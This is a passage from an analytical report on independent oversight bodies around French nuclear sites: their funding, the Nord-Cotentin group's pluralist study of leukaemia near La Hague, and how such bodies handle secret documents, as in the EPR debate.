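France then changed the institutions that the commissions deal with. Until 2025, the safety authority, ASN, took the decisions and a separate public institute, IRSN, provided the technical analysis. That separation was fairly new. IRSN's predecessor had belonged until 2002 to the French Atomic Energy Commission, which runs nuclear sites. The government wanted faster decisions for its new reactor programme, and in 2024 parliament voted to merge ASN and IRSN. The combined body, ASNR, started work on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2026).

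In 2023 the National Assembly rejected the merger that would create ASNR, but in 2024 it approved the merger by 260 votes to 259. The management scholar Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, objects that the merger removed a safeguard. Analysis and decisions used to be the work of two legally independent organisations, and now only ASNR's internal rules keep them apart. The law requires ASNR to publish its technical findings together with the decision they concern, but allows exceptions, notably because of the nature of a file. Lorino grants that the current leaders may mean well, but thinks less well-intentioned successors could use the new structure to interfere with the experts or hide their conclusions.

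The timing of publication may matter as much to the commissions as the exceptions. The institute had published the opinions it gave the authorities since 2016, except those on national defence, and had also trained the commissions' members. A commission that first sees the analysis on the day of the decision cannot use it to argue for a different outcome. It also has one fewer outside expert to consult, so it needs more money for its own studies.

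Lorino has advised the safety authority as an expert, which means he is not a neutral outsider. He has also published with Kerveillant, so his description of frustrated commission members is not wholly independent of hers. ASNR argues that combining research, analysis and control in one organisation makes dialogue with the public more continuous and easier to follow. Its *Feuille de route dialogue avec la société*, published in June 2026, commits ASNR to publishing its opinions and studies and helping outsiders build their skills. The document also states that dialogue does not mean sharing the decision. The merger is less than two years old, and nobody has yet shown that it made the commissions weaker or stronger.

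On 15 June 2026 ASNR, ANCCLI and the national committee on nuclear transparency marked the transparency law's twentieth anniversary with a joint statement. They described the commissions as essential for independent local monitoring, and named the recruitment of younger members among the tasks ahead. Money was not on their list, although the commissions had been asking for more of it for years. One reason may be that ANCCLI was signing alongside the regulator that passes on its state funding. (The commissions remain a live subject of research. Erne-Heintz, Maire and Debombourg (2026), in *The territoriality of information dissemination policies for nuclear power plants*, a seminar paper given in Strasbourg in March, set out to examine how they frame nuclear issues and spread information.)

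### Who pays

Local councils and the State fund the French commissions. In *énergie nucléaire*, a parliamentary question, Delebarre explained that under the system set up in 1981, councils should pay because they received business tax from the nuclear sites. That tax revenue also gives the councils a reason to keep the operator happy, as the members in Nord-Cotentin noticed.

The State's share passes through the safety authority. It was a little over 600,000 euros a year when the government answered a question from the deputy Gorce, and it rose to 1 million in 2012. ASN still reported about 1 million for 2018. The latest figure is 1.3 million euros a year for the 35 commissions and ANCCLI, given by another deputy, Laisney (2025), in *Financement des commissions locales d'informations*. He called this their whole budget, but it almost exactly matches the 1.295 million the government had planned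 to contribute for 2019, so it probably leaves out what the councils pay. If so, the grant has barely changed in six years, while prices have risen.

Divided equally, the 1.3 million euros would give each commission about 37,000, before any share for ANCCLI. ANCCLI's president told the commissions' conference in December 2025 that each needed 150,000 euros to work properly, or about 5 million in all. He has an interest in a high figure, but the sums are small for the industry. Lorino estimates that stopping a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about 1.2 million euros a day, which is about what the State spends on all the commissions in a year.

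The 2006 law allows commissions with their own legal personality to receive part of the tax on nuclear installations. The tax raised 576 million euros in 2017, and less than 1 per cent of that would cover the 5 million. But only about ten commissions have the necessary status, and the State has not put the rule into effect. The government told Gorce that it had not found the measure necessary. Panonacle's 2019 question, *Financement des commissions locales d'information des installations nucléaires*, drew a different explanation, that the measure was too complex. ASN had regularly urged the government to apply it.

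Parliament had also asked the government to report on the commissions' funding by July 2016. ANCCLI's *Rapport sur le financement des Commissions Locales d'Information (CLI)* (2016), its letter to the minister, says the deadline passed without ANCCLI receiving any news. In December 2025 Laisney was still accusing the government of failing to meet its funding obligations.

The commissions' work could be limited without cutting their budget. The government told Panonacle that the State's money went mainly on expert studies that the commissions ordered. These studies, such as the review that Fessenheim's commission bought from independent scientists, give members evidence that doesn't come from the operator. Without them, members rely on what the operator and the regulator tell them. At Cattenom the regulator also pays for the newsletter, which cost 13,750 euros in 2025. This funding is harmless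 as long as the editors feel free to criticise the regulator in the newsletter.

| Source of money | Example | Main protection | How the funder can weaken the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| State grant | French local commissions | The operator does not control the money | Freeze the grant or refuse to pay for awkward studies |
| Operator contract | Prince William Sound council | The contract lasts as long as the oil flows | Dispute what the contract covers |
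| Levy on the industry | Allowed by French law since 2006 but not put into effect | A formula sets the amount | Leave the rule unused or cap the amount |
| Philanthropy | Some outside evaluators of AI models | Neither the State nor the operator pays | Change priorities or let the grant lapse |

A long contract with the operator, like the Alaskan council's, can be safer than a yearly grant from a friendly ministry. With a levy, the industry pays under a rule that no single company controls, but this requires a law and a government willing to apply it. Philanthropy suits the early years, before any law exists, but a foundation owes the body nothing once a grant runs out, and residents can't vote out the people who run it.

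Whatever its motive, a funder can even end a review by withdrawing its money, without refuting any of the findings. In New Mexico, the US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work in salt beds at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. In 1978 it began to fund the Environmental Evaluation Group, a team of scientists who reviewed the project's safety for the state. Congress later attached the group to a state university, which gave the scientists some distance from the department, but the department kept funding them. The group reportedly closed in 2004, after the federal money ended. The repository had opened five years earlier, so officials could argue that the biggest safety questions were settled.

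### A checklist for founders

French experience and the theory of several advisers suggest the following checks. Nobody has tested them as a set, and the figures are judgements.

Seats:

- Write down the mistakes the decision-maker is most likely to make, and check that at least one member would lose from each of them and could obtain the evidence to show it.
- Let associations, unions and local communities choose their own delegates, so that neither the operator nor the decision-maker picks its critics.
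- Count how many voting members depend on the site for wages, tax revenue or grants, and keep them below half.
- Include someone who understands management and the organisation of work, since inquiries stalled there in Nord-Cotentin.

Terms:

- Appoint members for about six years and replace a third of them every two years, so that experienced members can train new ones.
- Allow removal only for stated reasons and by a vote of the other members.

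Conflicts of interest:

- Publish each member's employer, pension, shareholdings and grants, and the revenue that any council or association they represent receives from the industry.
- Keep members with declared interests, because their opposition is useful, but don't let anyone who depends on the operator chair the body or control its secretariat.

Money:

- Secure funding for at least five years, under a law or a contract that a court can enforce, with two years' notice before it ends.
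- Set aside a sum for independent studies that the members can spend without the funder's consent.
- Pay volunteers' travel costs and lost earnings. ASNR has undertaken to cover the costs of people who take part in its own consultations, and a monitoring body asks for much more of their time.

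## Producing a shared diagnosis

A shared diagnosis is an account of the facts that members chosen for their opposed interests can all accept, with their remaining disagreements written down. An operator and an anti-nuclear association won't agree on whether a plant should exist, but they may accept the same account of what it releases, how much of that reaches people and how certain the figures are.

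Without one, each side tends to pay for its own study and attack the other's. Mediators use the term joint fact-finding for the opposite practice, in which the parties to a dispute choose the questions, methods and experts together and then interpret the results together. (In Prince William Sound, the oil industry and its critics tried rival studies of tankers before they tried a joint one.) The French version is pluralist expertise, in which experts from public institutes, industry and critical associations do the technical work jointly. The work goes roughly in this order:

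1. Agree the question. It has to be one that evidence can answer, and it determines which data the members need.
2. Open the raw data. Once every member has the figures behind the published results, they can see which figures are missing.
3. Split the work. Nobody can check everything, so small groups take one part each, with critics in every group.
4. Test the assumptions. The groups have to fill the gaps in the data with assumptions, which members who know the place or the technology can challenge.
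5. Draft together. Members turn the tested results into a text and find out, from their arguments about the wording, what they still disagree on.
6. Record dissent. Members who can't accept a conclusion have their reasons printed beside it.
7. List what remains unknown. The dissenters' reasons often belong on this list, which supplies the questions for the next round.

The Nord-Cotentin Radioecology Group went through all seven steps between 1997 and 1999, and then started again.

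### The dispute at La Hague

The La Hague plant, at the tip of the Cotentin peninsula, reprocesses spent nuclear fuel and releases some radioactivity into the air and the sea. The state-controlled company COGEMA operated it in the 1990s. In 1995 the epidemiologist Jean-François Viel and his colleagues reported four cases of leukaemia among people under 25 in the surrounding canton of Beaumont-Hague between 1978 and 1992, when about 1.4 would have been expected. In January 1997 Viel and Dominique Pobel published a second study, which suggested a link between leukaemia and going to the beach and eating local fish and seafood.

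A local newspaper ran the headline "Absurd!", and COGEMA took the same view. Some mothers who discussed the issue in a school car park found neither the alarming nor the reassuring experts helpful, and founded a collective called the Angry Mothers. *Déconfiner l'expertise sur les faibles doses de rayonnements ionisants* (Remy and Estades, 2006) gives this account, based on the two sociologists' interviews with many of the people involved.

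Ministers first appointed a scientific committee, whose members worked for six months in open conflict. On the radiation question, they started from the models the operators used in their permit applications, and they recommended systematically comparing such models with environmental measurements. In the summer of 1997, the ministers gave this job to a new group under Annie Sugier of IPSN, the predecessor of the technical institute IRSN.

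Sugier insisted on inviting associations and local people. She told the sociologists that the operators opposed this and gave way only when the ministries backed her. Her institute still belonged to the French Atomic Energy Commission, so a group led by her and made up only of officials and operators would have had little chance of convincing the Angry Mothers.

### The question, the data and the working groups

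Nobody can tell from four cases of leukaemia what caused them, so the group asked how much radiation the young people of the canton had received from all sources, and how many cases of leukaemia those doses would be expected to cause between 1978 and 1996. It could then compare that number with the number of cases doctors had found. The group assumed that even the smallest dose carries a risk in proportion to its size. This cautious assumption meant that the operators could not dismiss the plant's contribution just because the doses were low. The ministers also wanted to know the doses of the most exposed residents, to inform a revision of the plant's permits.

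The members agreed at the start that they didn't have to reach a consensus. They were to make the critical analysis as complete as possible and to point out uncertainties and disagreements (Gilli, Réaud and Schneider, 2009, *Long-term environmental surveillance and health risk assessment*). They also had no duty of confidentiality. Any member could tell outsiders, including journalists, how the work was going, as long as they didn't announce conclusions before the group had validated them.

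The group had about 50 members, from the nuclear operators, public institutes, associations and foreign institutes. They divided into four working groups:

- The discharge group checked what the operators said they had released and reconstructed missing figures.
- The measurement group collected and interpreted readings taken in the environment since the sites had opened.
- The modelling group calculated how the releases spread and compared the results with the readings.
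- The dose group worked out who had lived in the area and how, and calculated their doses and their risk of leukaemia.

An error in the discharge figures would pass through the models into the dose estimates, so a critic who saw only those estimates could easily miss it. ACRO, a Normandy association with its own laboratory for measuring radioactivity, had a seat in all four groups. The full group met monthly to hear about each group's progress. The associations complained several times that the technical discussions were hard to get into.

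The operators now had to hand over all their figures and let others redo the calculations. One participant told Remy and Estades that they had never worked this way before. For COGEMA's plant, the group considered 75 radionuclides (radioactive forms of the elements), 39 of which were not on the list COGEMA had supplied. The additions hardly changed the total radioactivity released, but the members now had a list they had checked themselves, and the associations could no longer object that the calculation left out half the substances.

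### Testing the assumptions

The members could estimate the radioactivity in a crab or a cabbage by measuring it, or by using a model to calculate how much of the discharged radioactivity would reach it. If the two results differed, there was an error in the discharge figures, the model or the measurements.

The most striking mismatch concerned silver-110m, a radioactive form of silver. Calculations based on the local discharges gave concentrations in sea life that were on average 46 times too low, according to *« Mises à jour » de données scientifiques suite aux recommandations du groupe radioécologie* (Germain, Herbelet and colleagues, 2004), a later review in which Sugier took part. The estimate for chlorine-36 was too high. The group had no measurements of it, so it estimated the releases from the fuel's specifications and assumed that chlorine behaved like iodine in the plant. This made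 chlorine-36 an important contributor to the calculated dose. The group asked COGEMA and two public bodies to look for it, and the later measurements implied that releases into the air were at least 300 times lower than the estimate.

The members also had to reconstruct the population, because no register recorded who had lived in the canton. They estimated that 6,656 young people had spent at least a year there between 1978 and 1996. Of these, 5,506 had been born in the canton and 1,150 had arrived while COGEMA was building a new unit. The group used school records to help estimate the number of arrivals, and assumed that those born in the canton stayed until they turned 25. *Estimation of the Risk of Radiation-induced Leukaemia among Young People*, by Rommens, Laurier and colleagues, describes the method.

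Some assumptions concerned how people lived, and for these local knowledge could matter as much as physics. A member from ACRO pointed out that people in the area spread seaweed on their land as fertiliser. Seaweed concentrates many radionuclides, so the practice could carry radioactivity from the sea into vegetables. The specialists considered it negligible, something a few people had done in the past. A survey of local lifestyles by the research centre CREDOC, carried out for COGEMA, then showed that 12 per cent of people in the area still spread seaweed, so the group included the practice in its calculations.

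The ACRO member had known about the practice and why it mattered, but he had no number, and without the survey he might well have lost. It probably also helped that COGEMA had commissioned the survey, because the operators could hardly call it biased.

The associations lost a similar argument a few years later, when the group was studying chemical discharges and needed to know what people ate. CREDOC's sample near the plant was tiny and included only one person with an infant, so a working group used data for the whole district around Cherbourg, the nearest large town. The associations objected that townspeople grow less of their own food and spend less time on the beach. They also complained that the diets left out local products such as cider, rhubarb, honey and walnuts, although honey and nuts are known to concentrate pollutants.

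The members reread the survey together. An EDF expert said that country people now shopped at the same supermarket as townspeople, but this did not convince the associations' representative. He was convinced by the detailed comparison, which showed no great differences between the two ways of life, even in the number of days' holiday. At the end of the meeting he admitted that he was very surprised, and the group kept the data for the wider district.

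Each of these accounts comes from the side that won, with ACRO describing the dispute over seaweed and EDF the one over diets. But in both accounts, the group settled the dispute after someone made an objection specific enough to check and both sides accepted the answer from the same survey.

### The result and the reservation

By July 1999 the group had its estimate of how many cases of leukaemia radiation would have caused among the 6,656 young people:

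| Source of radiation | Calculated cases, 1978–1996 |
|---|---|
| Natural sources | 0.62 |
| Medical examinations and treatment | 0.20 |
| Weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident | 0.01 |
| Local nuclear sites | 0.0014 |
| All sources | about 0.83 |

These fractions are averages. A figure of 0.0014 means that in about 700 cantons like this one, the nuclear sites would be expected to cause one case in total. Routine discharges accounted for 0.0009 of the 0.0014. The rest came from two accidents at the plant, a break in 1979–80 in the pipe that carries waste water out to sea and a fire in 1981 in a storage unit.

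Over the same period doctors had found four cases, about two more than expected from national rates. To account for the two extra cases, the local sites would have had to be about 1,400 times more harmful than the group calculated. All four cases occurred before 1993, and Gilli and colleagues report that the excess was no longer statistically significant once the later years were included.

The group produced an overall figure and also tested Viel and Pobel's suggestion about local habits, which had started the dispute. Spending 80 minutes a day on local beaches made no significant difference to a young person's risk. Eating up to 500 grams of local seafood a day roughly doubled the risk of leukaemia from radiation, but mainly because seafood contains natural radionuclides such as polonium-210.

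The group wrote up its results as carefully as it calculated them. Sugier prepared a first draft, the leaders of the working groups amended it, and the full group then went through it line by line to add nuance. Members who disagreed could have an alternative proposal included in the body of the text or have their disagreement printed after a common conclusion.

They used the second option for the most important sentence in the report. All the members could accept that the calculation had given 0.0014 cases and that this was low compared with the number observed. But it was an average estimate and nobody had yet worked out its margin of error, so some members held that they could not yet say the discharges were unlikely to have contributed to the leukaemia cases. The printed conclusion includes this reservation and the reason for it.

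The dissenters still thought the exercise worthwhile. Several experts from associations said the mixed membership had widened the debate and other nuclear questions deserved the same treatment. They also said independent experts needed more money and staff to do all the necessary work. Their remaining doubts included the models of how radionuclides spread and the other possible causes of leukaemia.

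In its press release, *Findings of the Nord-Cotentin Radioecology Group* (1999), COGEMA called the conclusions "clear" and did not mention the reservation. It said the work showed "we do no harm, neither to health nor to the environment". The group had calculated a small risk of one disease from one kind of pollution, assuming that no dose is entirely harmless. In a later dispute with Greenpeace over liquid discharges, COGEMA attributed a dose estimate to an independent commission, though COGEMA's own experts had belonged to the group.

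A company can quote only the parts of a joint report that suit it. The group could have made this harder by publishing a one-page summary that included the reservation and asking every member to use that text. The operators would have had some reason to accept, since the summary would also have stopped their opponents from quoting the reservation without the 0.0014 figure.

The group kept the Angry Mothers informed throughout rather than depending on press releases to reach local people, and the mothers passed on residents' concerns. In October 2000, at the mothers' initiative, teams from about ten countries came to measure radioactivity around La Hague. The scientists stayed with residents free of charge and in return took measurements in their homes and gardens. The mothers were unhappy that COGEMA wanted to join in, but eventually accepted it for a limited part of the campaign. The technical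 report called the results rather reassuring and recommended continued monitoring of the most affected places. Schneider (2014), in *Experience from the French Nord Cotentin Study*, credits the group's work with opening a dialogue about how to interpret the results. He had worked on the subject for years and co-wrote the 2009 account, so his view is sympathetic.

### The second mission

In July 2000 the ministers asked the group to address two of the gaps it had listed itself, by working out the margin of error and studying the chemicals that the nuclear sites released. CRII-RAD, an association that measures radioactivity, had raised the possibility that chemicals contributed to leukaemia.

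For the margin of error, the group took the 0.0009 cases from routine discharges and identified the 214 quantities that affected this figure most. They included the amounts released, the rate at which radionuclides pass from seaweed to soil and the time people spent on the beach. For each, the members agreed on a range of plausible values, and they then combined the ranges in three ways:

| Method | Range of cases | Multiple of the 1999 estimate |
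|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the likely values of each quantity | 0.001 to 0.0024 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Possibility theory, which requires weaker assumptions about likelihood | 0.0004 to 0.0045 | 0.4 to 5 |
| Extreme values for everything at once | 0.00009 to 0.027 | 0.1 to 30 |

The first range lies above the original estimate, so that estimate was probably a little too low. But even the highest figure in the table is about one-seventieth of the excess of two cases, and it assumes that the whole population had habits that only a few individuals could have. According to slides presented at a November 2002 meeting of the French radiation protection society (SFRP, 2002), the analysis did not change the first conclusion that the discharges were unlikely to explain the excess.

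The associations' experts approved of the method but again declined to join in the conclusion. The group had left out of its uncertainty analysis the dose coefficients, which convert a person's intake of radioactivity into a dose, and the risk coefficients, which convert the dose into a probability of leukaemia. It used the international values for both because they rested on a scientific consensus and no agreed estimate of their uncertainty existed. The associations replied that the analysis was incomplete without these coefficients.

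They had a point, but a limited one. To explain the two extra cases, the risk coefficient would have to be wrong by a factor of about 800, even at the top of the first range. The same coefficient applies to natural radiation, so an error that large would mean natural sources had caused about 500 cases of leukaemia in a canton that had four. This objection doesn't apply to an error that affected only some of the plant's radionuclides, for instance in how they behave inside the body, but such an error would still have to be enormous.

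The disagreement therefore narrowed considerably between 1999 and 2002. The dissenters first objected that nobody had quantified the uncertainty, and later that the analysis left out two sets of coefficients. Remy and Estades saw a deeper division in the group, between members who thought they knew enough to act and members who wanted to investigate further first. More measurements won't necessarily resolve this division, because the two sides differ over how much doubt is acceptable.

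The chemical study was harder, because the operators had monitored chemicals much less closely than radioactivity. The group brought in chemical specialists and another association, Robin des Bois. The group found evidence that the sites had released 63 substances, and knew enough about 30 of them to assess the risk to health. The risks were generally low, except for dioxins from COGEMA's incinerator for ordinary waste. COGEMA shut the incinerator in July 2002, which cut the calculated risk by a factor of ten. The remaining risk was no cause for concern under the World Health Organization's method, but still significant under the US Environmental Protection Agency's. The group said it could not tell which method was more appropriate. It found no substance with a recognised risk of leukaemia, and warned that scientists know little about what causes the disease.

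Members and outsiders also kept sending corrections. The group had not analysed ACRO's measurements of strontium-90 in the sea after the 1979–80 pipe break, and including them raised the total for the local sites from 0.0014 to 0.002 cases. COGEMA asked the group to re-examine curium-244 and the amount of sand small children swallow, which lowered the calculated risk from routine discharges by 12 per cent. The research organisation WISE-Paris questioned the figures for iodine-129, and the group found that measurements had understated the iodine in liquid discharges from 1988 to 1993. Correcting this changed the calculated risk by less than 1 per cent. None of these changes affected the main finding, but a group that corrects itself at the request of both sides is easier to trust.

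According to Remy and Estades, the group worked on the ministers' questions for five years. A decision-maker who needs an answer in weeks can't use the procedure in this form.

COGEMA used the group's method in the impact study it submitted in December 1998, when it applied to have the plant's authorisation decrees revised. In 1999 the safety authority asked a panel consisting mainly of the group's experts whether the application was complete enough to go forward. The panel said it was not. After COGEMA changed the application, the panel accepted it as complete enough, with reservations about the incomplete study of chemical discharges. Residents could read this opinion alongside COGEMA's documents at the public inquiry.

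Germain and colleagues also credit the group with increasing monitoring around the plant, including more sampling for carbon-14 and iodine-129. Several of them took part in the work they describe, but a refusal followed by an amended file is fairly good evidence that the experts changed the application. It does not show that they changed the discharge limits in the final permits.

### Two other French bodies

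Remy and Estades contrast the group with an older French commission on genetic engineering, the Commission du génie biomoléculaire. Citing A. Roy's work, they note that the commission's questions were so narrowly about molecular biology that they left no room for economic, social or political ones.

Its successor, the High Council for Biotechnologies, created by a 2008 law to advise on genetically modified organisms, had two committees to correct this. A scientific committee assessed the risks, while associations, farmers' organisations, unions and companies sat on a separate committee for economic, ethical and social questions. This gave the wider questions their own forum, but it also meant that the critics mostly received the risk assessment after the scientists had finished it. A member like the one from ACRO, with a practical observation about how people use seaweed, would have sat on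 the committee that did not assess the risks.

In 2016 a member of the scientific committee resigned over a paper on new plant-breeding techniques, complaining that the council had not published his dissent with it. Several associations then left the other committee. The government abolished the council at the end of 2021 and divided its work among other institutions. The two-committee design was probably not the only cause. The council had to advise on one contested product after another, and many of its members disagreed about what kind of farming France should have, a question that risk assessment cannot settle. But in Nord-Cotentin the report included members' reservations, so most of those who had them did not need to resign to make them known.

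A later group on childhood leukaemia had an easier task. In December 2007 the German radiation protection office announced an excess of leukaemia among children under five living within 5 kilometres of a nuclear power station. The French authorities responded by setting up a pluralist working group under Danièle Sommelet, a professor of paediatrics independent of those authorities. Its report is ASN's *Nuclear power plant and childhood leukaemia* (2011). The 19 members included epidemiologists, children's cancer specialists, a representative of the association Source Vive and experts from WISE-Paris and ACRO. Pierre Barbey of ACRO provided some continuity with the Nord-Cotentin group, whose membership list in La Documentation française's *Note méthodologique sur l'impact des rejets de l'usine de retraitement* also includes an ACRO member with the surname Barbey.

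Sommelet's group was to assess the existing studies, say what research was needed and help inform the public. It did not calculate any risks itself. The members heard specialists through 2009 and spent most of their meetings in 2010 on drafting. They agreed that nobody had proven a direct link between nuclear power stations and leukaemia, and that studies covering many sites in France and Britain had found no significant increase. They added that this did not prove there was no risk. An earlier review by the technical institute IRSN had prompted the group's creation. That review classed the excess of leukaemia at La Hague as possible and those at Sellafield, Dounreay and Krümmel as confirmed.

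The group then asked for research on low doses, on the biology of leukaemia and on its other causes. One possible cause is infection. Studies presented at a seminar that Sommelet took part in had found more leukaemia among young children in rural areas after many newcomers arrived, though nobody has identified a virus. Building work at La Hague had also brought many newcomers to a rural area, so infection could explain the Nord-Cotentin cases, but it is no more proven than the other explanations.

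The group finished its report even though three of its 19 members left before the end. People who disagree about the answer can often agree on what to study next, since each side expects the research to prove it right. A research programme is therefore a good first product for a new body, but agreeing on one is a weaker test of the procedure than agreeing on a number like 0.0014, which could have counted against either side.

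### Does agreement hide the minority?

Critics of consensus argue that a joint text hides the views of the weaker members. The experts from industry and the institutes usually have more time, staff and data than the volunteers from the associations. A volunteer who objects alone at the end of a long meeting may give way, or accept a vague phrase that each side can interpret as it likes. Readers of the unanimous report then conclude that the associations were satisfied. On this view, the associations would do better to stay outside and publish their own studies.

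Recording dissent addresses much of this objection. Members who can reject a conclusion in print can accept the data and the method without seeming to endorse every conclusion drawn from them. They also have less need for vague wording. In Nord-Cotentin, the dissenters objected that nobody had quantified the uncertainty, and a year later the ministers commissioned a study to do so. An association with a rival report would have found it much harder to get the operators' data, let alone a government reply.

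The dissent has to be specific to work like this. Ringeard, Rommens and colleagues write in *Evaluation des impacts radiologique et chimique* that bringing out points of agreement and disagreement was one of the group's working rules, and that "certain members" preferred not to join in the assessment of the results. The 1999 report likewise uses the phrase "some members". A minister can't tell from either phrase whether 3 people disagreed or 20. A better record would give the dissenters' names and organisations, the exact sentence they reject, their reason, and the evidence that would change their minds. The last item also guards against members who dissent as a matter of policy, because they would have to say in advance what would satisfy them.

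Even a good record contains only the objections that someone was able to raise. The associations in Nord-Cotentin had a laboratory and trained scientists, and still said they lacked the means to check everything. If a body's critics have neither, its report may contain no reservations because nobody had the time or knowledge to find the weak points.

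## Working with confidential information

Few monitoring bodies are as free to talk about their work as the Nord-Cotentin group was. The documents they need often contain trade secrets, security arrangements or instructions for making something dangerous, and the holders will usually show them only to people who promise to keep the contents confidential.

A promise of confidentiality seriously limits a body without decision powers, because its main means of pressure is to publish what it finds. A member who signs a confidentiality agreement learns more but can say less than one who refuses. How serious this trade-off is depends on the kind of secret and the terms of access.

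### What each kind of secret justifies

In 2005, when EDF was planning a new type of reactor, the EPR, at Flamanville in Normandy, it told a working group on nuclear secrecy what it kept back as commercial secrets to protect itself from competitors. CPDP EPR's *Rapport de restitution du groupe de travail dit « Accès à l'information »* (2006) lists manufacturing processes, the firm's finances and its commercial strategy. Examples include some data on the structure that would catch molten fuel after an accident, the value of supply contracts and the dates of planned shutdowns.

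This is a good reason to keep such details from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not from an engineer who has no interest in competing and will sign a confidentiality agreement. It also does not apply to pollution data. Michel Prieur, an environmental lawyer in the group, cited the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, to argue that companies must disclose relevant emissions even if the figures are commercially sensitive.

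National security secrets protect against attackers, and the state decides who may see them. In France a reader needs both a security clearance and a "need to know". The senior defence official at the industry ministry told the group that the state must classify anything whose disclosure could help a person commit a malicious act. He applies this test to the route and escort of a plutonium convoy, which nobody is likely to dispute, but the test has no obvious limit. The official argued that harmless facts can become dangerous once someone compiles them, and that anyone who learns what a wall withstands can work out what would breach it.

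Some knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it. For example, a method for making a virus spread more easily may belong to university scientists who want to publish it, not to a company or government. The danger justifies withholding the steps needed to repeat the work, but usually not the fact that it succeeded or what it means for public health. The method may stay dangerous for decades, long after a trade secret would have lost its value. Every extra reader adds some risk, so a monitoring body should show such a method to as few of its members as possible.

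One document can contain all three kinds of secret, so its holder may be tempted to apply the strictest rules to every page. The members should ask the holder to specify which kind is claimed for each passage.

### Ways of seeing a secret document

A subgroup with security clearance reads everything, including defence secrets, and tells the other members whether the official conclusions are sound. No other arrangement gives members of the body as much access to the most sensitive files. But the state grants the clearances, so it can refuse them to critics whose word would convince the public. Cleared members also can't fully explain their judgement, so their colleagues have to trust them.

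In a reading room, members consult documents on the holder's premises and take no copies away. A company can agree to this quickly because little can leak, and it can admit all members instead of a chosen few. The arrangement works for a short document but is nearly useless for a long safety report whose calculations someone has to redo. Volunteers may also have to take a day off work for each visit.

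A confidentiality agreement with named experts lets them keep the documents and study them properly. The body can also choose its own specialists. However, the company may restrict what they examine or insist on approving their text. The body should let the company check the text only for secrets listed in the agreement, within a fixed number of days.

A trusted third party, such as an audit office, can examine the file and answer the body's questions. The members then remain free to speak, but they can't follow up a surprising answer by examining the file themselves. Critics are also unlikely to trust a third party they had no part in choosing.

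With any of these arrangements, the body and the holder of the information need to agree on redaction rules before anyone writes the report. The rules should list what the holder may remove, name the person who decides, set a deadline and allow an appeal to someone else. Otherwise a company can delete an embarrassing passage and call it a secret. Even good rules can't cover every case, and an official can use the argument about compiled facts against almost any sentence.

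The body also needs the right to state what it did not see and how that limits its conclusion. Members might write that they had no access to the calculations for an airliner crash and therefore take no position on whether the building would survive one. This costs almost nothing, and it stops readers from mistaking silence for approval. Occasionally the gap itself gives something away. More often the risk is that the same standard sentence appears in every report and readers stop noticing it. (Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies have to negotiate the same terms.)

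### The EPR debate

In 2005 France held its first national public debates on nuclear questions, one on the EPR reactor and one on long-lived radioactive waste. The law required these debates to be comprehensive and to include opposing views. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire, a federation of anti-nuclear associations, wrote a contribution that cited a classified EDF document on how the reactor would withstand an aircraft crash. The federation offered to send the document to anyone who asked. After a warning that printing this could lead to prosecution, the chair of the EPR debate, Jean-Luc Mathieu, cut the six lines containing the offer.

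Five environmental associations, including Greenpeace and WWF, protested to the prime minister. One compromise discussed in the talks that followed was, in effect, a cleared subgroup. Experts with different views would read the classified files and tell the public how good the assessments were, without revealing the files' contents. On 12 October the industry minister, François Loos, refused. He called the associations' questions important and legitimate, but said they could have only general answers and that the state's experts had already checked the industry's studies. The associations left both debates the next day.

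Some independent experts stayed and asked for a working group on access to information. It included EDF, the nuclear company Areva, the safety authority, the technical institute IRSN, defence officials, the local commissions' association and several critics, and it worked for about three months. The critics saw no classified files. They tried instead to find out where the secrets began, using five examples:

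| Subject | What the holders were willing to disclose | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash on the EPR | That the design allows for one, with a concrete shell and four separate safety systems | The threats considered and the exact strength of the protection |
| Plutonium at La Hague | The quantities | How the site stores and guards it |
| Plutonium transport | General principles | Routes, escorts and their weapons |
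| Reprocessed uranium | Total stocks and flows | The split between commercial contracts |
| Cost of nuclear electricity | That defence secrecy does not apply | The ministry's assumptions |

The critics then sent the defence official 26 more detailed questions. He replied that the threats, the standard of resistance, the method of assessment and the results were all secret. He also explained that the author of a document decides whether to classify it, and that his office did not systematically check those decisions.

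Greenpeace doubted that keeping plutonium convoys secret worked. Its activists had stopped a plutonium lorry in Chalon-sur-Saône in 2003 and concluded that anyone could find the convoys. The officials answered that an attacker who has to search for information may give himself away, and that Greenpeace had saved others the search. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about convoys, but a weaker defence of secrecy about the strength of a reactor building, because residents need that information to judge whether an accident could hurt them.

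Benjamin Dessus, president of the energy association Global Chance, made a more serious objection. A government can make a reactor safer from attack by strengthening it or by keeping its weaknesses secret. Citizens have a stake in this choice, but they can't discuss it because they can't see the facts. He reported that the industry had taken part in the discussion, while the safety authority had stayed silent and the defence officials had disputed the group's legitimacy at every meeting.

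The group made more progress with commercial secrets. GSIEN, the association of independent scientists that had reviewed Fessenheim, signed a confidentiality agreement with EDF and the debate's organisers, and read parts of the EPR's preliminary safety report. Its president, Monique Sené, said such work needs an agreement, money and a realistic timetable, and that negotiating the agreement alone takes about six months. GSIEN considered its review too short and too poorly resourced to count as a real expert assessment.

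The working group published its members' main contributions in full, along with 17 shared findings. Members agreed that EDF could treat a safety report as a public document and keep only certain parts confidential. EDF promised a public edition of the EPR report for the summer of 2006, and offered the Flamanville local commission an agreement like GSIEN's. The industry ministry released its 2004 report to parliament on the security of nuclear materials. But the minister's refusal stood. Dessus said the group now understood the defence officials' procedures better but had made little practical progress.

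More documents would not have solved everything. EDF had supplied a lot of material on paper and CD, including the environmental impact study, but according to CPDP EPR nobody consulted or questioned it. The group thought people mainly wanted to be able to trust what they were told, which is an argument for giving access to confidential information to a few experts whom the public already trusts.

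### Six other countries

The debate's organisers also commissioned a comparison with Switzerland, Finland, Britain, Germany, Sweden and the United States. The research association CEPN and the independent consultancy WISE-Paris produced it. CEPN's members were EDF, Areva, IRSN and the French Atomic Energy Commission, and WISE-Paris's director, Yves Marignac, was also the working group's rapporteur. The results are in *Accès à l’information sur la sécurité nucléaire* (Marignac, Schneider and Drouet, 2006).

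Switzerland, Finland and Germany had something close to the cleared subgroup that Loos had refused. Each had an advisory committee of 10 to 13 people, including academics, who signed confidentiality clauses to read licensing files and then published their conclusions. But the committees included very few independent experts and dealt mostly with accidents and rarely with sabotage. In Finland, the safety authority, STUK, had two staff among the ten members and reviewed the committee's opinions before publication. The French associations would probably have rejected a committee like that.

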